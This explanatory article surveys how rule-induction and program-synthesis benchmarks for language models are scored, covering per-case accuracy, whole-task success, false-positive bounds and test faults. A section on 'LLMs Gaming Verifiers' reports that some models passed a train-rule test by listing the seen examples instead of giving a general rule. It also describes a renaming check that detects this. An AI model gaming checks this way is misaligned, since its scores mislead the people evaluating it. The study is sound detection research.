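The much smaller losses on List Functions suggest that the form of the rule matters. Those rules were in plain English, whereas the MiniSCAN grammars used a formal notation meant for a parser. Neither asking GPT-4 to reason step by step nor taking a majority vote of several answers closed the gap.

Even so, a written rule can help a model that has to apply it without a computer. In another experiment, GPT-4 proposed, checked and applied rules by itself. It solved 52.0% of the List Functions tasks and none of the MiniSCAN tasks. Its List Functions score was 12 percentage points higher than with direct prediction and 9 points lower than when a computer ran the rules.

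Qiu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to understand its own rules, although they didn't expect it to apply them as well as a computer would. The weakness looks much smaller in o3. With text input, o3 drew the right grid in 96% of the cases where it stated the intended rule, and the figure was about the same when it couldn't run Python. Those cases may have been the easier puzzles. The corresponding figure for Claude was only 77%.

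### Stating a rule and acting on it

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether newer models can act on a rule over several steps. The models play a text game in which a warrior has to defeat a guardian. In half of the eight kinds of task, the guardian's class and role determine which weapon will work. In one of these, the class "ranger" adds 2 to the required weapon size and the role "berserker" adds 1, so a guardian with both requires a weapon of size 3. In the other half, class and role determine extra steps, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon. The model reads accounts of earlier fights, which contain enough information to work out the rule, and then faces a guardian with a new combination of class and role.

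The researchers separately ask the model to state the rule, and another language model grades the statement from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right), with 0.5 for a partly correct rule. The score for acting is the success rate multiplied by an efficiency. If a task allows n attempts and the model succeeds on attempt t, then

**efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)**

which is 1 for success on the first attempt and 0 for success on the last.

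Across 48 pairs of a model and a task type, better rule statements tended to go with better actions (rank correlation 0.54). The correlation was 0.72 for choosing weapons but only 0.36 for extra steps, and the latter correlation could be due to chance. Among the seven human participants, the correlation was 0.85.

Some individual pairings differ widely. The last column below gives the average score of a player who ignores the rule and tries the options in random order without repeating any.

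| Model | What the rule determines | Stating the rule | Acting | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Weapon size from class, colour from role | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Weapon size from class, except for one role | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Number of rituals from class and role | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Kind of extra step from class, timing from role | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

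Zheng and colleagues equate an efficiency of zero with trial and error, but trial and error scores zero only in the worst case, when the last option tried is the right one. Llama's efficiency of 0.42 is exactly what trial and error would give on average, so it isn't evidence that the model knew a rule it couldn't state. Gemini's 0.60 is too high to be explained by trial and error.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that models sometimes copy a weapon or a procedure from earlier fights. In one kind of task, performance peaked when the model had seen too few fights to determine the rule, then declined as it saw more. The scores followed the success rate of a player who guesses among the weapons already seen.

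GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, could partly state the rule about extra steps but did worse than trial and error. Carrying out the steps is itself difficult for some models. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.27 higher when it only had to name the right procedure than when it had to perform it, and 0.10 higher when it only had to name the right weapon.

### Where rules and answers agree

Other studies find that models that state better rules also give better answers. In *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model to infer a rule from a few images with questions and answers, then answer a question about a new image. In some tasks, the rule is a hidden arithmetic operation, and in others it links what the images show to nonsense words. Across this model and three others, the more often a model's rules were correct, as judged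 by another language model, the more questions it answered correctly.

This evidence is limited because it compares only the averages of four models. Both averages could rise together even if a model stated correct rules on some questions and gave correct answers on others. The language model that judged the rules had also filtered the training data, so the trained model had learned from rules that this judge approved.

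The training results are also mixed evidence for the value of stating rules. Training raised accuracy over eight tests from 50% to 72%, but a version trained without worked examples of finding rules, and rewarded only for right answers in the right format, reached 68%. Simply telling the untrained model to find the rule and apply it raised accuracy on one benchmark from 20% to 40%, which is more convincing evidence.

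*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compares GPT-4's stated rules with its answers case by case. It uses a standard test of concept learning, in which objects vary in size, colour and shape, and a hidden rule determines which are "wudsy". After seeing some labelled objects, GPT-4 stated a rule and used it to label the next few. It then saw the correct labels and repeated the process, for about 75 objects per hidden rule. The researchers translated GPT-4's stated rules into Python and ran them on the same objects. For 34 hidden rules that combine features with words such as "and", "or" and "not", the programs gave the same label as GPT-4 for 96.3% of the objects.

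But the stated rules were often wrong. GPT-4's final rule was equivalent to the true one for only 15 of the 34. When the true rule was "blue or green", for instance, GPT-4's final rule covered green objects, blue triangles and blue rectangles, but not blue circles. If all colours and shapes are equally common, this rule labels eight in nine objects correctly, a per-case accuracy of 89%. It would label 18 objects in a row correctly only about 12% of the time.

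Agreement of 96.3% is also less impressive for yes-or-no labels than it would be for grids. GPT-4's later labels were 93% accurate, and its stated rules fit 90% of the labels it had already seen. Labels and rules with those accuracies would agree about 85% of the time even if their errors were unrelated.

Harder rules provide better evidence of whether GPT-4 follows the rules it states. Loo and colleagues also used 78 rules that depend on the other objects shown, such as "same colour as another object". GPT-4's final rule was wrong for all of these, and only 69% of its later labels were correct. In a sample of 16 of the rules, its stated rules fit 77% of the earlier labels, so its stated rules and later labels would have agreed about 60% of the time if they were unrelated. They actually agreed 95.5% of the time. GPT-4 therefore seems to have followed its stated rules even when they led to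 wrong answers.

### Does a model use the rule it states?

A stated rule is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they check whether the rule would produce the answer. Beger and colleagues checked this by hand and found that o3's rule matched its grid in 98.1% of cases with text and 97.4% with images. The lowest figure for any model was 92.4%.

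The graders seem to have been lenient with images. In 94 cases, about a fifth of the cases with a classifiable rule, o3 stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid. The graders must have counted most of these as matches because the errors appeared to be visual.

Even an exact match doesn't show that the model used the rule it stated. In the puzzle about the row of colours, both rules give the same cell, so Claude could have picked the middle cell and then described its choice badly. To tell which rule Claude used, a tester would need further inputs for which the rules give different cells. Loo and colleagues cite earlier work in which models wrote plausible explanations for whatever answer their instructions told them to choose. They still argue that a shared source for the rule and the labels is the simplest explanation of such close agreement.

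The agreement may also depend on whether the model is asked for its rule and its answer together. Beger et al. and Loo et al. had the model give both in the same response, so it could fit one to the other. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, the model states the rule separately, and its rules and answers match less closely.

Asking for a rule can also change how a model answers. When GPT-4 had to state a rule first, its accuracy on later objects fell from 98.7% to 93.4% on the simpler rules and from 73.7% to 68.7% on the harder ones. Li, Cao and colleagues found a larger drop for GPT-4o on lists of digits. If a model works differently when it predicts directly, without stating a rule, then even a faithful rule explains only the answers that came with it.

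## If a rule passes every hidden case, is it the right rule?

The clumsy list rule in the opening section got four of five hidden cases right. If the tester had left out [6, 1, 9, 5], the rule would have counted as solving the task. A wrong rule that passes its test is a *false positive*. Whole-task success can include false positives because the hidden cases are only a sample of the inputs the rule covers.

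Suppose that a rule gives the wrong output for a share ε of all inputs, and that the tester draws m inputs at random. The rule passes all of them with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

**ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)**

A rule with an error rate above ε would pass every hidden case less than 5% of the time, so when a rule passes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most ε.

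| Random cases passed | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For about 30 or more cases, the limit is close to 3/m. Most of the tests described so far have between one and ten hidden cases per task, so a single solved task is weak evidence that the rule is right for every input.

The chance that a passing rule is good also depends on how many bad rules the model produces, so it is not the same as the 95%. A model might produce rules that are exactly right in half of its tasks and right on 90% of inputs in the other half. With ten hidden cases per task, all of the right rules would pass and so would 35% of the flawed ones (0.9¹⁰), so about a quarter of the passing rules would be wrong. With 30 hidden cases, about 4% would be wrong.

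The calculation assumes that the model settled on its rule before the tester drew the cases. If a model could submit 20 unrelated rules, each with an error rate of 26%, the chance that at least one of them passed ten cases would be 64%. For the same reason, the observed examples don't count toward m, because the model chose its rule to fit them. Chan and Cotterell use a version of the bound that allows for such a choice:

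**error rate ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / N**

Here N is the number of random inputs on which the program agrees with the true one, *p* is the program's prior probability, and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With 100 inputs, the limit is about 10% for a program with a prior probability of one in a thousand, and about 17% for one in a million.

### Rare inputs and new kinds of input

Even a tight bound on the error rate allows mistakes on rare inputs. For example, a program might calculate everyone's age correctly except for people born on 29 February. About one birthday in 1,461 falls on that date, so the program would pass a test of 100 random birthdays 93% of the time. Its error rate is far below 3%, so the bound would be correct even though the program is wrong for everyone born on that day.

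The bound also applies only to inputs from the source that the tester sampled. The program for reformatting telephone numbers failed because two of the six hidden numbers had country codes that were not two digits long. If the tester had drawn numbers only from countries with two-digit codes, the program could have passed thousands of cases. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on simple logic problems in which networks answered perfectly on new problems from the same source as their training data, but their accuracy fell to chance on problems from another source.

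In practice, a designer or a language model usually writes the hidden cases rather than drawing them at random, so the formula doesn't strictly apply. The test may be stricter than random sampling if the hidden cases include unusual inputs, and more lenient if they all resemble the observed examples.

### Approximate and exact learning

Learning theory has a standard that fits this kind of evidence, called *probably approximately correct* learning. It requires that, with high probability, the learner ends up with a rule that has a small error rate on inputs from the same source as its examples. If the learner chooses from a list of H possible rules that includes the true one, it can take any rule that fits

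**m = (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε**

random examples. For a million possible rules, an error rate of 5% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 340 examples. Rare inputs do little harm under this standard. The learner will probably never see them, but they will seldom come up in the test either.

*Exact learning* requires the right output for every input. György and colleagues trace it to work by E. Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1988. They describe it as concerned with a rule's worst error on any input rather than its average error. If each answer is either right or wrong, the worst error is 0 for a perfect rule and 1 for a rule that makes even one mistake. Whole-task success also requires every output to be right, but only for a handful of inputs.

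György and colleagues argue that AI systems need exact learning for deductive reasoning, where one wrong step can invalidate the conclusion. They prove that good average performance doesn't lead to exactness, even for some very simple rules, unless the training is tailored to the problem or uses an enormous number of examples. They concede that practical uses may not strictly need a correct answer for every new input.

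Examples can guarantee that a learner finds the exact rule only if there are strong limits on what the rule can be. The letter-rewriting functions in *InductionBench* had such limits, and a finite set of examples was enough to identify them, but no finite set is enough for programs in general. A learner could get further if it could check whether its proposed program was right and get a counterexample when it wasn't, but no method can do this for every program.

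No method can determine whether two programs behave the same way for every possible pair of programs. For any program P, we can write a second program Q that receives a number n, runs P for n steps, and outputs 1 if P has finished by then and 0 if it hasn't. Q behaves like a program that always outputs 0 if and only if P never finishes. A method that could compare any two programs could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that. People can still prove that particular pairs of programs are equivalent, and a computer can compare two programs completely if they accept only a manageable number of inputs.

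### Searching for a counterexample

A tester who cannot prove that two programs are equivalent can still search for an input on which their outputs differ. *CodeARC*, the test with 1,114 hidden Python functions, uses two software tools to compare the model's program with the hidden function in this way. If the tools find such an input, *CodeARC* shows it to the model, which may revise its program once. The tools can miss a difference, so the test can still accept a wrong program.

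The best of the 18 models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered 52.7% of the functions when their names were hidden and 59.5% when the names were visible. Wei and colleagues also examined the first program that o3-mini wrote for each function, combining both versions of the test:

| o3-mini's first program | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at least one of the ten given examples | 722 | 32.4% |
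| Fits all ten examples but fails the search | 640 | 28.7% |
| Passes both | 866 | 38.9% |

Of the first programs, 67.6% fit the ten examples, and 42% of those failed the search for differences. On grid puzzles, only about 9% of the programs that fit the examples failed on the hidden case, but a single case is a much easier test than a search for differences.

Some of the differences the tools find are minor. In one task, the hidden function checked whether all items in a list are different. The model's first program compared the items in pairs, which worked on the ten examples. The hidden function used a Python "set", which raises an error for certain kinds of items. The tools found an input containing such an item, and the model switched to a set. For most purposes, the first program would have worked just as well.

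Wei and colleagues interpret the 28.7% as cases in which ten examples don't fully specify the function. But ten examples don't fully specify the functions that o3-mini got right either, because infinitely many programs fit any ten examples. The model produced the intended program in those cases and another one in the rest. The gap therefore depends on how many wrong programs fit the examples and on which fitting program the model tends to produce.

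The other results in the paper support the same conclusion. Raising the limit from 10 examples to 30 increased o3-mini's success rate from 51.3% to 56.1%. Showing the function's name, which adds no examples but suggests what the function is for, raised the rate by a similar amount.

### Two rules that fit, one that generalises

In *INDUCTION*, Batzoglou (2026) measured how much the choice among fitting rules matters. Each problem shows several small "worlds" of objects with properties and relations, where some objects are labelled. The model must write one logical formula that picks out exactly the labelled objects in every world. Batzoglou then tested the formulas that got every label right on five new worlds per problem. The table shows the share of new worlds in which a formula made no mistakes.

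| Model | Formulas about as short as the hidden one | Longer formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 97.6% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.6% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7% | 15.9% |

These formulas all fit the observed worlds perfectly, but the long ones often consist of separate conditions that happen to work for particular worlds, so they are of little use for a new one.

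Harder problems might lead to longer formulas, which would make length look more important than it is. Batzoglou therefore compared formulas that different models wrote for the same problem, leaving out any identical to the hidden one. The compact formulas were right in 86.9% of the new worlds and the much longer ones in 12.5%. Both had fitted the same evidence, so the difference comes from the choice of formula.

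Preferring short formulas isn't enough when too many formulas fit the evidence. In another version of the test, the formula has to match the labels exactly in about eight worlds and fail to match them in about two others, which many formulas besides the hidden one can do. GPT-5.4 solved 79% of these problems, but even its short formulas matched the labels in only 12.1% of the new worlds where they should have.

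Shortening a formula afterwards also has limited benefit. The later paper *Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026) used a program to simplify formulas that fit the observed worlds, without changing any of their answers on those worlds. Most of the simplified formulas behaved the same as before on new worlds, and overall accuracy improved only modestly. A model that writes a short formula has probably found the pattern, whereas a long formula may never have contained it.

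### Using the test inputs to choose

In some situations the user already has all the inputs and lacks only the outputs, as with a spreadsheet column that is mostly blank. Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, use these inputs to choose among the programs that fit:

1. A language model writes 32 or more different programs.
2. A computer discards those that fail on the observed examples and runs the rest on the test inputs.
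3. The system picks an input whose answer will eliminate many of the remaining candidates, whichever answer turns out to be chosen.
4. A language model sees the competing outputs for that input and selects the most plausible one.
5. The system discards every program that gives a different output, and repeats steps 3 to 5 until the remaining programs agree on all the inputs.

In one task, the observed example maps "ILP 2009, Leuven, Belgium, July 02-04, 2009" to "Belgium". One test input is "ILP 2007, Corvallis, OR, USA, June 19-21, 2007". Some candidate programs return "OR" because they take whatever follows the city, and others return "USA" or nothing. The model picked "USA", which reduced the six candidate programs to two.

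Lee and colleagues report both per-case accuracy and whole-task success. The results below cover only tasks for which the model had written at least one right and one wrong candidate, so that there was a choice to make. GPT-4.1 chose among the candidates and made the direct predictions.

| Tasks | Method | Per-case accuracy | Whole-task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editing, 4 hidden cases | Random fitting program | 79.9% | 66.6% |
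| | Direct prediction | 93.7% | 85.7% |
| | Choice using test inputs | 96.3% | 93.3% |
| Python functions, 10 hidden cases | Random fitting program | 88.2% | 70.6% |
| | Direct prediction | 87.2% | 59.7% |
| | Choice using test inputs | 95.6% | 85.9% |
| One-row grid puzzles, 3 hidden cases | Random fitting program | 28.7% | 24.0% |
| | Direct prediction | 68.1% | 41.9% |
| | Choice using test inputs | 80.8% | 71.8% |

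On the Python functions, a randomly chosen program that fit the examples and direct prediction were one point apart on single cases but 11 points apart on whole tasks. Using the test inputs to choose a program did best on both scores in all three sets. The newest models in the study also improved on the full set of text-editing tasks, where whole-task success rose from 82.8% to 89.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 80.0% to 90.2% for DeepSeek-V3-0324.

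The method is designed to get the given inputs right, and Lee and colleagues say that the generality of the program is not their main concern. A program chosen this way could do worse on other inputs, so they tested the chosen Python programs on ten inputs that were not used to choose them. The programs did less well on these new inputs when the system had used only a few test inputs, but nearly as well when it had used 20 or more.

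The choice also depends on which rule the language model rates as plausible, which doesn't help if the data is meaningless. In one task, the observed example turned "worCiqshrbrgrplzaaBirqvwic" into "wor". The intended rule was to keep everything before the first capital letter, but keeping the first three letters also fits. For "htvpAsgrwbsoeigjvtryhtfp", the model returned "htv" instead of the correct "htvp". Lee and colleagues conclude that a system should ask the user in such a case.

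### Asking for the most informative example

Chan and Cotterell's method chooses between candidate programs by requesting true outputs. A language model writes 64 programs, and a computer runs them on 64 sample inputs and groups those that give the same outputs on all of them. Each group has a probability based on how likely the model was to write its programs. The system then requests the true output for the input that should reduce uncertainty most, and eliminates the groups that gave a different output. It stops when one group has more than half of the probability.

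*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose four groups are equally likely. If all four give the same output for an input, learning that output gives no information. If three agree and one differs, it gives 0.81 bits on average, and if they split two against two, it gives 1 bit. In the list task from the opening section, asking about [6, 1, 9, 5] would separate "take the first item" from the clumsy rule, but asking about [5, 7, 8] would not, since both rules give 5.

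If every answer provides at least one bit of information, the right group's probability at least doubles with each answer. A group that starts with a probability of 1 in 32 then needs at most five answers to pass one half. Random testing is much less efficient, because the number of answers it needs grows as the tester demands a lower error rate.

Chan and Cotterell tested the method on the CodeARC functions with six small models, and compared it with letting each model choose its own questions. These are the success rates of three of them, starting from ten examples:

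| Model | Model chooses its questions | Most informative question |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29.9% | 41.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 26.4% | 22.6% |

Olmo 3, the newest of the six, improved most, and Ministral was the only one that got worse. The comparison slightly favours the models that choose their own questions, since they could also submit a program to the testing tool, see a counterexample and try again.

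Most of the gain comes from sampling many programs and asking about more inputs, rather than from choosing which inputs to ask about. When Olmo 3 started from one example and chose its own questions, it succeeded 6.3% of the time. Sampling 64 programs and returning one from the most probable group, without asking any questions, raised this to 15.9%. Adding questions about random inputs raised it to 24.3%, and asking the most informative questions instead gave 24.1%. The informative questions reduced the average number of examples needed from 7.1 to 5.9.

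With one starting example, between 34% and 63% of runs settled on a wrong program, depending on the model. Olmo 3 was right in about 28% of the runs that settled. If its probabilities had been accurate, it would have been right in over half of them, because the system settles on a group of programs only when that group has more than half of the probability. Chan and Cotterell prove that, with exact calculations, the method ends on a wrong group only if that group started with a higher probability than the right one and fits every answer received. Their models often gave a wrong program a large share of the probability from the start, so the system stopped asking too early. In another 13% to 49% of runs, none of the programs the model wrote fit all the answers. Better questions can't help in those runs because the right program isn't among the candidates.

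### Rules that only list the examples

The most extreme way to fit the observed examples without a general rule is to list them. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that some models do this on *SLR*, the test about eastbound and westbound trains. The models were told to write a short logical rule that captures the pattern in the trains' features, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Some answers instead stated that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. Others were written as rules but named individual cars, such as "a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1". These answers passed because SLR scores rules on trains that the model has already seen.

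Helff and colleagues detect such answers by renaming the objects, so that "train0" might become "t1", and running the model's rule again as written. The colours, lengths and other features stay the same, so a rule about red cars gives the same results as before. A rule that mentions train0 fails because no train has that name any more. The researchers counted the answers that passed on the original trains but failed after the renaming. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks in which the answer still worked after renaming.

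| Model | Failed only after renaming, per 1,000 tasks | Passed after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 47% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 55% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 13 | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 82% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 45% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0 | 12% |

The renaming check can change scores a lot. Without it, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 84%, ahead of GPT-5 at 82%. Over 90% of the failures were in the harder half of the tasks. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini gave more answers that depended on names, but it also found many more rules that didn't.

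As far as Helff and colleagues know, all the models in the table were trained with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones, though they are only presuming this for OpenAI's models. Eight other models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had probably not been trained this way, and they produced no answers of this kind. The two Olmo 3 models had been, but they produced none either, so the training doesn't always lead to listing.

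The check shows whether an answer depends on the names of the objects, but not why the model gave that answer. Helff and colleagues suggest that the answers naming individual cars may be attempts to hide the listing, but a model that found no pattern and still followed the required format could give the same answers. A rule can also pass the check and be wrong. "A train is eastbound if it has a red car" passes under any renaming, even if the true rule is about long cars and the red cars in the examples all happen to be long. Only testing on further trains could reveal that mistake, and it would also reveal the answers that merely list cars.

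A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train tasks for about 500 steps. One copy was rewarded for rules that worked on the original trains, and the other for rules that worked after renaming. The first copy's scores before and after renaming rose together until about step 250. Then its score on the original trains kept rising while its score after renaming levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. The second copy's gap stayed close to zero throughout.

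## Which score should an evaluation report?

Which score to report depends mainly on how people will use the outputs, a point Devlin and colleagues make about spreadsheets. A user who wants to fill a whole column may care most about whole-task success, because a column that is right in every row needs no checking. If the software suggests one cell at a time, per-case accuracy may be more useful, since the user sees each suggestion and can reject it.

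In their own experiment, the choice of score didn't change the ranking, because program writing scored highest on both. The choice would have mattered for GPT-3.5 on Qiu and colleagues' list functions, where direct prediction had higher per-case accuracy but hypothesis refinement solved more whole tasks. A developer using GPT-3.5 for similar work would do better with direct prediction to suggest individual cells and with written rules to fill columns.

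Neither score measures how easily a user would notice a mistake. The program for reformatting telephone numbers was right for every two-digit country code. In a column of 500 mostly British and German numbers, a user could miss its few errors, but would notice at once if every row were wrong. Both columns would fail on whole-task success, and the column with few errors would score almost as high as a perfect one on per-case accuracy.

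### Telling weak models apart

Partial credit is most useful when no model can solve whole tasks. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of 10,000 programming problems. The model reads a description of the problem in words and writes a Python program, which is run on hidden tests, 21.2 per problem on average. The paper reports the average share of tests passed, which corresponds to per-case accuracy, and "strict accuracy", which corresponds to whole-task success.

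| Model | Introductory: tests passed | Introductory: solved | Interview: tests passed | Interview: solved | Competition: tests passed | Competition: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 5.64% | 1.00% | 6.93% | 0.33% | 4.37% | 0% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 7.40% | 1.30% | 9.11% | 0.70% | 5.05% | 0% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 14.68% | 3.90% | 9.85% | 0.57% | 6.54% | 0% |
| GPT-3 175B | 0.57% | 0.20% | 0.65% | 0.03% | 0.21% | 0% |

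None of the four models fully solved a competition problem, so they could be ranked on those problems only by the share of tests they passed. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that strict accuracy, which counts only fully solved problems, might hide improvements in models this weak, but they expected that later research might need only strict accuracy.

The table also gives a reason to distrust partial credit. Both GPT-2 models passed a larger share of tests on interview problems than on introductory ones, although the interview problems are harder and the models solved fewer of them. The interview tests were probably easier to pass by luck.

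### Faulty hidden cases and added ones

Whole-task success is more sensitive than per-case accuracy to mistakes in the test. Suppose that 1% of hidden cases have the wrong expected output, and that these errors are independent. A perfect model would have a per-case accuracy of 99%, however many cases each task has. But it would solve only about 90% of tasks with ten cases each (0.99¹⁰), and about 37% of tasks with 100 cases each. The drop in whole-task success is smaller if the errors are concentrated in a few tasks.

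Faults of this kind have affected SWE-bench Verified, a major benchmark in which models fix problems in real software and have to pass every test. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, or 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of these tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) warns against applying this rate to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had selected hard tasks. Even if all the other tasks were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so these faults could account for most of the remaining failures.

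Partial credit would not always have helped. In one task, the tests import a helper function, "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions. If a correct solution lacks that function, the tests that depend on the import can't run, and the solution gets no credit for them under either score.

Audits can also change many individual results without changing the average much. *CodeAssay* (2026) repaired the tests, descriptions and reference solutions of a coding benchmark, which changed 9.0% of 1,890 verdicts. Because 83 programs went from passing to failing and 87 went the other way, the overall pass rate rose by only 0.2 points.

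Adding sound hidden cases lowers whole-task success too, even if the model hasn't changed. Under the beta distribution, the model in the earlier example, with a per-case accuracy of 65% and a within-task correlation of 0.5, would solve 34% of tasks with eight hidden cases, 27% with 16 and 14% with 100. Its per-case accuracy would stay at 65%. Whole-task scores from benchmarks with different numbers of cases are therefore not comparable.

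### Credit for trivial answers

The main argument against partial credit is that a model can earn a lot of it without grasping the rule. Many programming problems have only two possible answers, YES and NO. If the answer is YES on four of a problem's five tests, a program that always prints YES passes 80% of them but gets no credit under whole-task success.

Whole-task success has the same weakness when a task has very few cases. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand GPT-Neo's successes on problems with two or three tests. Eight of the 12 successes on problems with two tests were false positives, as was one of the six on problems with three. They considered the effect small because the nine wrong programs amounted to under 1% of the problems with so few tests. But GPT-Neo passed only about 56 of the 5,000 test problems, so wrong programs made up about a sixth of its successes.

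Later benchmarks guard against this when they select tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a dataset in which every evaluation problem has at least five hidden or generated tests, with at least two different correct outputs among them, so a constant answer cannot solve a problem, though it can still earn partial credit. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) goes further and discards every test that a dummy program passes.

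Partial credit within a single hidden case is even easier to earn. A guide from ARC Prize, which runs the ARC competitions, mentions that some teams track the share of cells they get right in each output grid. In a puzzle that changes only a few cells of a large grid, a model could return the input unchanged and get nearly every cell right.

### What code benchmarks report now

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its early coding model Codex, left out the share of tests passed from its APPS results. Whole-task success is still the usual main score. In *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026), for example, a model resolves a task only if its change makes all the target tests pass and breaks none that passed before.

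Several recent studies add partial credit as a second score. *LoopsBench* (2026) defines both a resolve rate and a test pass rate. In an example from *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a change that repairs seven of ten target tests receives 0.70 in partial credit but counts as unresolved. The study weights every task equally in the average, however many tests the task has.

In *ProgramBench*, a model receives a working program and its documentation but no source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The benchmark has 200 tasks, with a median of 770 tests per task. Yang, Lieret and colleagues tested nine models in May 2026. None solved any task, so the researchers also counted the tasks in which a model passed at least 95% of the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 reached that threshold in 3.0% of tasks, Opus 4.6 in 2.5% and Sonnet 4.6 in 1.6%, while the other six models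 never reached it.

This threshold still left six models tied at zero, but they differed in the share of tests they passed in each task. Yang, Lieret and colleagues consider that share useful only for comparing models. One failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, and a program that passes 80% of the tests doesn't necessarily have 80% of the original's functions.

### How many hidden cases does a task need?

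Grid puzzles have so few hidden cases that the two scores can hardly differ. Chollet and colleagues count a puzzle as solved only if every hidden grid is right, but the 2026 contest on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles uses a form of per-case accuracy. Its final score is the average over all hidden grids, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*.

The difference between per-case accuracy and whole-task success matters little in practice, because most of the puzzles have only one hidden grid. With the mix of puzzles tested on people, the gap could not exceed about 17 points, even if a model missed exactly one grid in every puzzle that has several.

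At the other extreme, *FindStatBench* (Dan, 2026) uses 2,329 rules from a public database of combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements such as permutations and graphs. Some rules, called statistics, turn an object into a whole number, and others, called maps, turn it into another object. The model sees a description of the rule and at most five examples, so this isn't pure rule induction. The model then writes one Python function, which a computer runs on about 2,370 hidden cases per task on average.

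| Model | Per-case accuracy | Whole-task success | Tasks with all cases right | Some right | None right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.0% | 49.3% | 1,148 | 511 | 657 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.1% | 49.2% | 1,147 | 295 | 883 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.0% | 48.4% | 1,126 | 633 | 466 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 24.5% | 571 | 1,179 | 579 |

Even with so many cases, the two scores are only 4 to 8 points apart for these models. Under the beta distribution, whole-task success would keep falling as the tester added cases. But the models must have had exactly the right rule in many tasks, and adding cases would not have made them fail those tasks. Claude's partly correct programs got about a third of the cases right on average, so near misses can't have been common.

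Claude and gpt-oss-120b score nearly the same on both averages, but the last three columns show that gpt-oss-120b failed completely on many more tasks. In 548 of them its program had a syntax error, often because the model reached its output limit while reasoning, before it wrote out the answer. A higher limit might therefore help gpt-oss-120b considerably, whereas Claude more often failed because its rule was wrong.

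Dan computes per-case accuracy over all 5.52 million hidden cases together, so tasks with more cases count for more. Maps make up 14% of the tasks but 65% of the cases. This weighting makes almost no difference for Claude, which scores 56.3% when accuracy is averaged within each task first. The weighting did matter in an experiment on 199 of the tasks, where Qwen3-235B did worse with five examples than with none. Its per-case accuracy on maps fell from 70.8% to 43.5%, and Dan traces the entire fall to three tasks, one of which has 61,219 hidden cases.

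Scoring whole-task success over many cases also requires very reliable expected outputs. If 1% of the cases in *FindStatBench* had independent faults, a perfect model would solve almost none of the tasks, so faults must be rare or confined to a few kinds of object. On binary trees and set partitions (181 tasks), five representative models all had a per-case accuracy below 6%. Dan attributes this to the difficulty of the objects. A fault in how these tasks represent the objects could produce the same pattern, and reporting per-case accuracy would not correct for it.

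### When the observed examples contain errors

If some of the observed examples are wrong, a rule that fits all of them can be worse than one that doesn't. Suppose someone mistyped the third output in the list task from the opening section, so that [7, 3, 5] gives 3 instead of 7. "Take the smallest item" now fits all three examples and the true rule fits only two, so a system that requires a perfect fit would reject the true rule.

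Devlin and colleagues tested this by adding random typing errors to the observed examples in their spreadsheet tasks. They changed the selection step to keep the program whose outputs were closest to the examples, character by character, instead of requiring an exact match. Each wrong character then lowered whole-task success by about 2 percentage points. Excel's FlashFill, which relied on exact matching, solved 92% of the tasks with clean examples. With typing errors, it solved 6%, while the neural network solved 80%.

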